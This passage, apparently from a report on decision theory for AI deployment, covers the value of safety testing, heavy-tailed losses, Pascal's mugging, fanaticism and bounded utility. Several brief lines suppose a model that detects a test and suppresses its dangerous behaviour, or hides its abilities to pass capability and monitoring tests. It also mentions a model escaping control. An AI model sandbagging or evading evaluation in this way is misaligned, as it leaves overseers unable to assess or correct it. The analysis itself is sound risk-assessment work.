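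When nobody can assign probabilities, OMB advised agencies in 2003 to describe several plausible scenarios and discuss in words which is most likely. It also advised them to consider more research before issuing a rule, especially one that involves irreversible or large upfront investments. Farber, who names runaway AI as a case where probabilities can't be assigned, criticises OMB for not explaining how to build the scenarios or what to do with the results. An agency or developer willing to use rough probabilities can calculate whether more research would be worth its cost.

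### What a perfect answer would be worth

The value of information is the fall in expected loss from learning something before choosing. Its upper limit is the expected value of perfect information, which assumes that the decision-maker learns the truth for certain:

> Value of perfect information = lowest expected loss when choosing now − average of the lowest expected losses when choosing after learning the truth

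Suppose the developer in the deployment example thinks its model has a 90% chance of being fairly safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Without the restriction, the probability of catastrophe per quarter is 1 in a million if the model is fairly safe and 91 in a million if it is dangerous. The average is 1 in 100,000, as in the base figures, and the restriction removes four-fifths of the risk in either case.

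With $10 trillion at stake, a developer that has to choose now will restrict the model, for an expected loss of $70 million. If it first learned that the model was fairly safe, it would keep it unrestricted and face an expected loss of $10 million, instead of the $52 million it would face by restricting it. If it learned that the model was dangerous, it would restrict it anyway. The information therefore has a 90% chance of saving the developer $42 million, which makes it worth $37.8 million.

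With $1 trillion at stake, the developer would keep the model unless it learned that the model was dangerous. Learning this would save $22.8 million and has a 10% chance of happening, so the information is worth about $2.3 million.

| Loss if the catastrophe happens | Best choice now | Best if fairly safe | Best if dangerous | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Keep | Keep | Keep | Nothing |
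| $1 trillion | Keep | Keep | Restrict | $2.3 million |
| $6.25 trillion | Keep or restrict | Keep | Restrict | $40.5 million |
| $10 trillion | Restrict | Keep | Restrict | $37.8 million |
| $225 trillion | Restrict or withdraw | Restrict | Withdraw | $364.5 million |
| $1 quadrillion | Withdraw | Restrict | Withdraw | $225 million |
| $80 quadrillion | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw | Nothing |

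A larger loss does not always justify more testing. The value of knowing how safe the model is peaks at the two break-even lines, where two options are equally good on the developer's current estimate. For losses above $225 trillion, that value falls again, and it is zero from $2.25 quadrillion upwards because the developer should withdraw the model even if it is fairly safe.

The zero in the last row depends on the developer considering only two possible probabilities of catastrophe. If it also gave a 10% chance to a quarterly probability as low as 1 in 100 million, learning that this was true would change its choice from withdrawing to restricting, and the chance of learning it would be worth about $29 million. But when the potential loss is this large, no realistic test could show that the probability is low enough to change the decision. With $80 quadrillion at stake, the developer should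 withdraw the model unless the quarterly probability is below about 1 in 36 million. To show that with 95% confidence from a safety record alone, it would need more than 100 million quarters without a catastrophe.

### Tests that make mistakes

Real tests miss some dangerous models and raise false alarms about safer ones. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of fairly safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like the developer's, 100 would be dangerous and 900 fairly safe. The test would flag 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the fairly safe ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false. It would pass the remaining 830 models, including 20 dangerous ones.

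If the model passes the test, the average probability of catastrophe is about 3 in a million. With $10 trillion at stake, restricting the model is worthwhile only above 6.25 in a million, so the developer should keep it. Keeping it saves about $25 million compared with restricting it, and the model has an 83% chance of passing, so the test is worth about $20 million. That is a little over half the value of perfect information.

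A slightly worse test can be worth far less. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the average probability after a pass is 6.23 in a million, just below the threshold, and the value of the test drops from $20 million to about $120,000. A model that detected the test and suppressed its dangerous behaviour could cause such a drop, and the developer might not notice.

The better test has no value if the loss would be only $1 trillion, because the developer would make the same choice after either result. A warning raises the average probability to about 43 in a million, but at that loss the developer should keep the model unless the probability is above 62.5 in a million.

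Researchers have published few, if any, calculations like these for real AI evaluations or pauses in deployment. Even ordinary cost-benefit analysis was missing in 2022, when Phillips-Robins wrote that no public regulatory assessment had tried to value the regulation of misaligned AI. One obstacle is that the calculation needs the share of dangerous models that a test would miss, which a developer can't learn just by counting how often its own model misbehaves in the test. Researchers can try to estimate this share by planting flaws in models and counting how many the test finds, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

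### Running a risk while waiting

A test also takes time, and the model may do harm before the result arrives. The test can be dangerous too, as AISI's exercise was for the people whose systems Mythos 5 attacked.

Suppose the better test takes a month, the developer is planning for a year, and $10 trillion is at stake. Costs and risks accrue evenly, and the figures exclude the price of the test.

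| Plan for the year | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Keep the model without testing | $400 million |
| Restrict the model without testing | $280 million |
| Keep it for a month while testing, then choose | $215 million |
| Restrict it for a month while testing, then choose | $205 million |

The developer's best option is to restrict the model first and lift the restriction if the model passes the test. Testing then saves $75 million over the year, compared with $20 million for a single quarter, because the developer can use the result for the remaining 11 months.

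### Restrictions that can be lifted

The $75 million saving depends entirely on the developer being able to lift the restriction after a pass. If it could not, perhaps because its customers had moved permanently to a rival, the fourth plan would cost $280 million, the same as restricting without a test, and the developer would do better to keep the model in full service while testing. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to change course after learning more.

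The same reasoning can also count heavily against full service. If the developer lets anyone download the model, it cannot get the copies back after a warning. If a month of unrestricted access made later restriction impossible, the third plan would cost $400 million, almost twice as much as restricting first. A developer therefore needs to consider both which option has the lowest expected loss today and which options it could still reverse in a month.

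Withdrawal also looks cheaper when it is temporary. With $1 quadrillion at stake, withdrawing the model for a year costs $2 billion. If a month of study could show for certain which kind of model it was, the developer could withdraw it for that month, then return it to restricted service if it was fairly safe, for an expected loss of about $1.2 billion. A pause without such a study would save nothing. The imperfect test described above would not be good enough, because even after a pass, the remaining risk would be too high to put the model back into service.

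These savings also assume that the developer will act on the result. A company under commercial pressure may explain away a warning or lift the restriction despite it, and then the test has no value, however accurate it is. The developer can make a warning harder to ignore by deciding before the test which results would keep the restriction in place, and by giving someone outside the company the power to enforce that decision.

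## How tiny probabilities of vast losses come to decide everything

The developer in the deployment example should withdraw its model even if the chance of losing $80 quadrillion is only 1 in 30 million. Its decision therefore depends on an event that will almost certainly never happen. The same problem arises in statistics, when a few extreme losses dominate an average, and in philosophy, in the question of whether any chance is too small to matter.

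### When a few extreme losses make up most of the average

So far, each catastrophe in the deployment example has had a single size. A real one could have many sizes, and an expected-loss calculation needs their average. Statisticians often describe heavy-tailed losses with a Pareto distribution:

> P(loss > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α, for *x* of at least *m*

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss, and the tail exponent α determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. If α is 1.1, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls by a factor of about 12.6 each time that loss grows tenfold. The losses grow almost as fast as their probability shrinks, so each tenfold range of losses adds 79% as much to the average as the range below it. For any exponent above 1,

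> mean = α*m* / (α − 1)

With an exponent α of 1.1, the mean loss is 11*m*, although half of all losses are below 1.9*m*. The worst fraction *q* of outcomes accounts for *q*^(1 − 1/α) of the mean. That share is about two thirds for the worst 1% (0.01^0.091) and more than a quarter for the worst one in a million.

At an exponent of exactly 1, every tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the mean, so the mean is infinite. Below 1, each larger range adds more than the last.

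Past losses are a poor guide to such a mean. With an exponent of 1.1, a record of 100 losses has a 37% chance of including none from the worst 1% of the distribution. The average loss across such records is only about a third of the true mean.

Suppose the catastrophe in the deployment example would cost at least $1 trillion and might cost far more.

| Tail exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | Lowest expected loss |
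|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 trillion | $3 trillion | Keep |
| 1.1 | $1.9 trillion | $11 trillion | Restrict |
| 1.004 | $2.0 trillion | $251 trillion | Withdraw |
| 1 | $2 trillion | Infinite | Withdraw |

The typical catastrophe is almost the same in every row. The decision depends on an exponent that nobody can measure without a record of AI catastrophes.

An analyst can make the mean finite by counting every loss above $80 quadrillion as $80 quadrillion. With an exponent of 1, the mean is then about $12 trillion, so the developer should restrict the model. With an exponent of 0.5, the tail is so heavy that the mean depends mostly on the limit. It is about $565 trillion with the $80 quadrillion limit, and about $57 quadrillion if the analyst raises the limit ten-thousandfold to include future generations.

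### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could fail for climate change in a similar way. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people today should give up to guarantee a little more consumption in an uncertain future. That amount depends on marginal utility, the benefit of the extra consumption, averaged over all possible futures.

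Weitzman assumed that marginal utility rises without limit as people get closer to having nothing, and that analysts have to infer how widely possible futures vary from limited data. Even if growth would follow a thin-tailed bell curve with a known spread, uncertainty about the spread gives the combined distribution a heavy tail. Under these assumptions, the average marginal utility is infinite, and it seems that people should give up almost everything they have for protection.

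Suppose marginal utility rises a hundredfold whenever consumption falls to a tenth, but each further fall of that size is only ten times less likely than the one before. Each step towards ruin then adds ten times as much to average marginal utility as the previous step, so the total grows without limit. With a bell curve of known spread, the probabilities would eventually shrink fast enough to keep the total finite.

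Weitzman, who did not take the infinity literally, set a floor under consumption, related to the value people would place on the survival of civilisation. He showed that the answer grows without limit as the floor drops. Setting a floor makes the answer finite, but it still depends heavily on the chosen floor and the shape of the tail, and data provide little evidence about either.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. If the tail is thin enough, or marginal utility stops rising at some point, the average is finite. He also thought unlimited marginal utility was implausible, because it would commit society to spending trillions of dollars to deflect an asteroid no matter how small its chance of hitting the Earth, and people do not make choices like that.

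Nordhaus added that governments can learn as the climate warms and cut emissions if the outlook is bad, which removes part of the tail. This reply is weaker for AI because warming takes decades, while a model that escaped control might leave little time for a response. His objection to unlimited marginal utility applies to AI as much as to asteroids.

### Errors in the safety argument

Even when losses have an agreed limit, a very low probability may be wrong because the argument behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two possibilities. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

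> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

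The chance that a paper has a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Researchers who checked a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

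An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because physicists of his day did not know about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

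Physicists made a similar mistake about the Brookhaven accelerator, the machine in Posner's calculation. They put the chance that it would create dangerous matter at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in it after the accelerator had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe anything else. Their corrected estimate was lower, less than 1 in a trillion per year, but it relied on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

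*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme figure from a talk by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano. He spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva. The chance that such an estimate is mistaken is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Mangano and Steven Giddings gave no probability in their written analysis, but they made several arguments, each covering the possibility that the previous one was wrong. The first was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case similar black holes produced by cosmic rays should already have done harm. If that reasoning also failed, the long lives of certain dense stars would show that no dangerous kind of black hole was being produced. Ord and colleagues consider this much stronger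 than a single argument, although they still wanted further analysis before the machine started.

The same approach could help the developer in the deployment example. Suppose $80 quadrillion is at stake and the developer's safety argument puts the quarterly risk at 1 in a billion. If the developer takes that figure at face value, restricting the model is the best option, with an expected loss of $66 million. Allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed, as described above, raises the risk to about 1 in a million, and the developer should withdraw the model. A second, fully independent argument of the same quality would lower the risk to about 2 in a billion, and restriction would again be best.

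Safety arguments for AI may not be independent. A model that hid its abilities could pass both a test of what it can do and a test of whether monitoring would catch it, so the arguments based on those tests would fail together.

The objection that an unknown error could just as easily make the true risk smaller is reasonable for an estimate of 50%, but an estimate of 1 in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. A more serious objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous and the two risks cancel.

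A misaligned model has known routes to disaster, so the risks do not cancel so neatly, though they may cancel in part if withdrawing the model strengthens a less careful rival. The remaining probability is hard to get down to 1 in a billion, and almost impossible to get down to 1 in 10⁴⁰. If the possible loss can keep growing, the expected loss will eventually outweigh any cost of avoiding it.

### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

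Mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that expected value can give absurd advice about long shots. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds the same amount to the expected value:

> ½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

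The expected winnings are infinite, so someone who maximised them would pay any price to play, despite a 75% chance of winning $4 or less. The prizes roughly follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, because doubling the prize roughly halves the chance of winning at least that much.

If the bank had only $80 quadrillion, the game would be worth about $57. This limit resolves the problem for money, but not for prizes such as happy lives, whose value may have no such limit. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that the unlimited game is, strangely, better than every prize it can pay, so a winner would always want to exchange the prize for another play.

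Pascal's mugging leads to a similar result without infinite quantities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised the problem, and Bostrom published a version in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a huge reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But as long as Pascal gives the promise some fixed probability above zero, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the exchange worthwhile.

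Suppose the developer in the deployment example receives an anonymous message threatening disaster unless it withdraws the model, and thinks there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that the threat is real. The sender can threaten a loss of any size, and if it exceeds $5 × 10²⁸, the expected loss from ignoring the message is more than the $500 million cost of withdrawal.

The developer might reply that larger threats are less believable, but this works only if the probability of the threatened loss falls at least as fast as its size grows, however large it becomes. The developer could also reply, as with the pencil, that obeying the message is just as likely to cause the disaster as ignoring it. That is a good answer to an anonymous message, but it would be a poor one if the sender had evidence.

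Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, thinks that paying in cases like this is rationally permissible but not required. He finds the same difficulty in an argument by Bostrom, who estimated that a civilisation descended from ours could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10³⁰ saves 10²⁰ lives in expectation, far more than the number of people alive today.

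An unlikely moral theory can determine a decision, just as an unlikely outcome can. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a rescue robot whose choice depends entirely on a moral theory to which it gives 1% credence, because that theory assigns much larger numbers to every outcome.

### Beckstead and Thomas's sequence of gambles

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem remains even without the rule of multiplying probabilities by values. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on.

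Each exchange looks like a good one. But after 50,000 exchanges, the owner has a ticket with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of giving them 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life, and they die that night.

The sequence also works with losses. A disaster with a 99.9% chance of killing a hundred people looks worse than one that will certainly kill ten. A disaster with a slightly lower chance of killing a thousand looks worse still. If every such step makes matters worse, then after enough steps, a nearly impossible disaster of enormous size must be worse than ten certain deaths.

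Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory allows an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently large gain to outweigh any sure gain.
- A *timid* theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of a gain, however much larger the gain becomes.
- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

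Recklessness is essentially what other philosophers call fanaticism. Its counterpart for losses, negative fanaticism, implies that for any sure loss and any probability, however small, there is some loss so large that the sure loss is better than that probability of the larger one.

Small changes to a gamble can expose a problem with timidity, the view that a slight fall in the chance of success can outweigh any increase in the number of people saved. Suppose a rescue machine has a 10% chance of running and will save 1,000 people if it does. An engineer alters it so that, when it runs, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is surely an improvement. The engineer then makes further changes, keeping the odds the same but each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes in total, the machine has a 9.9%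 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who accepted every change cannot consistently hold that a fall from 10% to 9.9% outweighs any increase in the number saved.

Recklessness has problems too. It allows gambles that, like the St Petersburg game, are better than all of their possible results. With modest extra assumptions, it also makes any chance of an infinite gain, however small, better than any finite gain. A negatively reckless developer would have a similar problem with infinite losses, since it would pay any finite amount to reduce their probability. Beckstead and Thomas focus on recklessness and timidity, and are not inclined to give up transitivity. They leave open which of the two is less bad.

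### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that people should choose a tiny chance of a vast enough gain over a certain but modest one. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy minds to exist in the distant future. A fanatic, in Wilkinson's sense, would fund it even if the chance were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

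Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

The philosopher Bradley Monton makes a different objection, that people live only once and make too few choices for extreme long shots to pay off. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people are choosing for themselves, but replies that the fate of the world depends on the choices of many people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed.

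His positive case includes the sequence of ever larger and less likely gains, but he thinks critics can escape it by rejecting one of the exchanges. His next argument is harder to avoid. A critic might say that no number of lives saved with a probability of 1 in a trillion could outweigh saving 1,000 people for certain, but that some huge number at the same probability could outweigh saving one person for certain. If both sides of the one-person comparison are multiplied by 1,000, the critic has to reverse the ranking, although only the scale has changed.

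The critic could instead say that a 1-in-a-trillion chance of a gain, however large, does not outweigh even the smallest sure benefit. Then, somewhere between that probability and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

Suppose each additional happy life adds less value as the total number grows, so that no future is good enough to justify an extreme long shot. Wilkinson's Egyptology objection is that the ranking of two policies today could then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, which neither policy can change. So a government might need archaeological evidence to decide whether to fund AI safety.

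A critic of fanaticism can avoid this by insisting that a known, fixed past never affects the ranking. Wilkinson responds with the Indology objection, which concerns someone who prefers a sure benefit to a long shot but is very uncertain how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less.

If that uncertainty has the right heavy-tailed shape, adding it to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the sure benefit to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. Philosophers call this stochastic dominance, and almost all agree that a dominant option is better. The critic must therefore take the long shot. But the critic also knows that years of research would replace the uncertainty with a definite fact about the Indus Valley, and that they would then prefer the sure benefit whatever the fact was. Wilkinson finds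 this inconsistency more absurd than fanaticism.

Tarsney had already established the mathematics behind the objection but drew a more moderate conclusion. Given a certain amount of background uncertainty, many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value become dominant, while gambles that rely on sufficiently tiny probabilities do not. People would then be rationally required to take many sensible risks but could still refuse the mugger.

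### Russell's assessment

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that the Indology argument for fanaticism contradicts itself. The argument assumes that a dominant option is better, and that one option is not better than another now if it would not be better no matter what someone learned. Russell proves that these assumptions together imply that fanaticism is false.

The proof uses a generalised St Petersburg game, which fanaticism makes possible. Two such games are run independently, and the prizes in one are slightly improved. The improved game dominates the other, so it must be better. But once the player learns its prize, it is worth only that finite amount, while the other game, still unplayed, is better than any finite prize. The improved game would therefore not be better whatever the player learned, so the two assumptions give opposite answers.

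In a related objection to timidity, Beckstead and Thomas argue that it makes the value of creating lives here depend oddly on what happens in a distant galaxy. A general rule against such dependence would support their argument, but Russell shows that this rule also conflicts with stochastic dominance.

Suppose game W produces happy lives on St Petersburg terms, and games X and Y each have the same odds but one life fewer in every prize. W is clearly better than either. Russell links X and Y with an extra coin. On heads, X produces one life and Y produces one fewer than twice W's number. On tails, they swap. X and Y each keep the right odds, but together they always produce exactly as many lives as two copies of W. If distant events never mattered, having W both here and in another galaxy would be better than having X here and Y there, even though the total number of lives is always the same.

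These results do not refute fanaticism. The rule about distant events is consistent with stochastic dominance if it applies only to gambles with a finite number of possible outcomes. This limited rule, together with a further assumption about trading value between places, implies fanaticism. But Russell sees no clear reason to accept the limited rule without accepting the general one.

Another of his results matters especially for losses. Suppose the value of *n* happy lives is −2^(−*n*). Each additional life adds half as much value as the last, so no number of lives could justify a gamble that is extremely unlikely to succeed, and adding a fixed number of past lives never changes how options rank. This looks like a way to reject fanaticism while avoiding the Egyptology objection.

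Extending the formula to unhappy lives, by letting *n* be negative, means that each additional unhappy life does twice as much harm as the last. A 1 in a million chance of 20 unhappy lives is then worse than one unhappy life for certain. Someone who adopted the formula to avoid fanaticism about gains would become fanatical about losses. More generally, Russell proves that a set of plausible principles, including the irrelevance of a fixed past, leads to fanaticism about gains, losses or both.

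Russell finds neither of the original arguments persuasive, but he does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. Every consistent view he considers has strange results, and he thinks it is too early to be confident in any of these views.

The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) argues that people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, since they managed without it for most of history. This is sensible advice about the devil's tickets, but it doesn't help a developer decide how large a loss must be before the theory fails, or what to do then.

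### Is concern about AI catastrophe a case of Pascal's mugging?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Forecasts from the 2022 tournament support this. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

The opposing case is stronger for individual decisions, because a developer does not control the whole risk from AI. If the experts' 3% were spread evenly over the roughly 300 quarters left in the century and ten comparable models, each model would carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 per quarter, the same as in the deployment example. The superforecasters' figure would give about 1 in 800,000. An even split is crude, since later and more capable models may carry most of the risk, but it shows that each model's quarterly share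 can be small even when the total risk is substantial.

For a single donor or employee, the share would be much smaller still. Russell finds it troubling that people might give up preventing thousands of malaria cases to very slightly reduce the risk of an extreme catastrophe, from AI or another cause. Most such sacrifices would end up making no difference.

A low probability of harm does not by itself make a precaution foolish. Russell gives the example of a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday party to avoid infecting her grandfather with Covid-19. Her cough is probably an allergy, so she is probably disappointing her mother for nothing, but staying away may still be right. Governments also spend large sums on assessing asteroid impacts, although Ord and colleagues put the annual probability of a large impact at about 1 in a billion.

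*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) argues that what ultimately matters is how things turn out, rather than how much difference one person makes. A voter has a tiny chance of deciding an election, but the preferred candidate already has a substantial chance of winning, and one more vote raises that chance slightly. Similarly, humanity already has a substantial chance of surviving AI and other dangers, and a safety measure raises that chance slightly.

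This description does not remove the discomfort. Suppose someone can either take a sure gain of 1 or raise the chance of gaining a million from 49.9999% to 50.0001%. No outcome here has a tiny probability, but Tarsney expects anyone who disliked the original long shots to dislike this gamble too. He then proves that a general ban on such trades conflicts with three very plausible principles: preferences should not form a cycle, an obviously better option should be preferred, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He suggests that people may be rationally permitted, but not required, to take these gambles.

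Whether the deployment example is a mugging depends on what the developer counts as the loss. The table shows the best option at four probabilities, assuming the restriction always removes four-fifths of the risk. The loss in the last column is $10⁵⁷, based on a 1% chance that Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives is right and a value of $10 million per life.

| Quarterly probability if kept | People now alive ($80 quadrillion) | Another million years of humanity ($800 quintillion) | Bostrom's estimate ($10⁵⁷) |
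|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| 1 in a billion | Restrict | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| 1 in a trillion | Keep | Restrict | Withdraw |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | Keep | Keep | Withdraw |

At 1 in 100,000, the risk to people now alive is enough to make the case for withdrawal without counting future generations, and it would still be enough if the true probability were 300 times lower. A developer who dismissed this case as Pascal's mugging would also have to dismiss many ordinary safety measures.

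The charge is much more convincing in the last column, where the developer should withdraw the model even if it is as safe as Mangano thought the Large Hadron Collider was. Any other choice would be justified only if the probability were below about 2 in 10⁴⁸. No test could establish a probability that low, so a loss of that size makes the evidence irrelevant, as the mugger's promise does.

The figures in the table assume that withdrawing the model reduces the world's risk. If withdrawal instead sent users to a more dangerous rival, a larger potential loss would strengthen the case for keeping the model. When the stakes are enormous, even slight doubt about whether withdrawal raises or lowers risk can reverse the answer. A developer who wants ordinary evidence to matter again has to limit how much a loss can count or decide which probabilities are too small to consider.

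## Capping the loss or ignoring small probabilities

Utility is a number used in decisions to represent how good or bad an outcome is. Bounded utility limits how high or low that number can go, so a tiny probability of an enormous loss counts for little. Another way to keep such probabilities from dominating a decision is to treat any probability below a chosen threshold as zero.

### Arguments for a limit

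In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed a solution to the St Petersburg game, based on the idea that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. If utility rises with the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth the same as a sure $4. But *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (Yukalov, 2021) explains that larger prizes bring the problem back. If a game that ends on toss *n* pays e^(2ⁿ) dollars instead of 2ⁿ, its expected utility is infinite even with logarithmic utility.

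The mathematician Karl Menger generalised this point by showing that, for any utility scale with no upper limit, someone can design prizes that make the expected utility infinite. He concluded that utility must have an upper limit. The economist Kenneth Arrow also derived an upper limit on utility, from assumptions about rational choice. Robert Aumann defended Menger's argument against the objection that no bank could pay such prizes. He pointed out that a prize need not be money.

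Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard set of rules for rational preferences, also imply that utility is bounded, and Kosonen notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) that other standard sets do too. One of these other sets includes a rule called continuity. Suppose an ordinary day is better than losing $1, and losing $1 is better than some disaster. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of the disaster, with an ordinary day otherwise, is better than a certain loss of $1. If losses have no limit, there could be a St Petersburg game in which the outcomes are numbers of deaths and the expected loss is infinite. Even the smallest chance of having to play it would be worse than losing the dollar, so continuity fails.

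People with unbounded utility can also be caught in a money pump, a series of trades in which they pay for something they could have had for free. Kosonen gives an example with the two St Petersburg games from Russell's proof. Someone with a ticket for the improved game would, after seeing their prize, pay $100 to exchange that prize for a play of the ordinary game. Because they foresee this and prefer the improved game to the ordinary one, they pay $50 in advance to rule out the exchange. They could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer.

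### Capping the loss in the deployment example

One simple way to cap a loss L is to replace it with

> Counted loss = K × (1 − e^(−L/K))

where K is the cap. If K is $100 trillion, a loss of $1 trillion counts almost in full, as $995 billion, while a loss of $80 quadrillion counts as almost exactly $100 trillion. The table applies three caps to the $80 quadrillion case. The costs of restricting and withdrawing the model are too small for the formula to change them noticeably.

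| Cap | Keep | Restrict | Withdraw | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 million | $52 million | $500 million | Keep |
| $100 trillion | $1 billion | $250 million | $500 million | Restrict |
| $1 quadrillion | $10 billion | $2.05 billion | $500 million | Withdraw |

With a cap, the developer no longer has to settle how much extinction matters, because raising the loss from $80 quadrillion to $10⁵⁷ would leave every figure in the table almost unchanged. The developer's choice depends instead on whether the cap is below $6.25 trillion, above $225 trillion, or between these two break-even points.

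Evidence for any particular cap is hard to find. Yukalov mentions a defence of a cap from neuroscience, that neurons can fire only so fast, so the value people feel must level off at some point. People's moral reactions to large disasters similarly fail to keep up with the number of deaths. But these findings concern feelings, and someone who feels no difference between a million deaths and a hundred million can still know that the second is worse. Yukalov also reports the philosopher Robert Martin's objection that any limit is subjective and would vary between people and circumstances.

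### Problems near the cap

Disasters well above the cap count as almost equally bad. Suppose the cap K is $100 trillion and a safety measure would turn a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction into the same chance of 50 million deaths. At $10 million per death, the measure reduces the expected loss by $795 billion without the cap, but by only about $7 million with it.

Kosonen gives an example in which a coin toss creates many unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. If the loss from those lives is already close enough to the cap, adding a second lollipop on tails can justify creating far more unhappy lives on heads.

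The cap also encourages gambling with large losses. With K at $100 trillion, a certain loss of $100 trillion counts as $63 trillion, but a 50% chance of losing $200 trillion counts as only $43 trillion. The rule therefore favours the gamble, although both options have the same expected loss in dollars.

Larger gambles make the problem worse. Ten million certain deaths count as a loss of $100 trillion, while an even chance of human extinction counts as $50 trillion, so the rule favours the gamble here too. If the 10 million victims are a random sample of humanity, the gamble raises everyone's risk of death from 1 in 800 to 1 in 2. Kosonen proves a general version of this result. If the value of a population is the sum of its members' well-being, and a rule bases decisions on a bounded function of that sum, it will sometimes favour an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

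The exponential formula also has a problem with gains. If the developer enters a gain as a negative loss, its counted value grows exponentially with its size. With K at $100 trillion, a 1-in-a-million chance of gaining $2 quadrillion, about 17 years of world output, would outweigh certain extinction. Russell found the same pattern in his formula for happy and unhappy lives. Capping gains as well as losses prevents this, but the ranking of two options can then depend on how good the rest of the world is, which is the basis of the Egyptology objection.

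### How defenders of bounded utility reply

Defenders of a cap can say that utility in standard decision theory only represents a person's choices under risk, and does not measure how bad an outcome is. Tarsney explains that someone who values every life equally can maximise any increasing function of the number of lives saved and still satisfy the standard axioms. On this reading, a person with a capped loss function can agree that eight billion deaths are twice as bad as four billion.

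This answers the objection that the cap treats some victims as worthless, but it doesn't eliminate the strange choices. It also makes the theory very permissive. Tarsney points out that the axioms alone don't require anyone to prefer saving 1,000 lives for certain over a 1% chance of saving 1,001.

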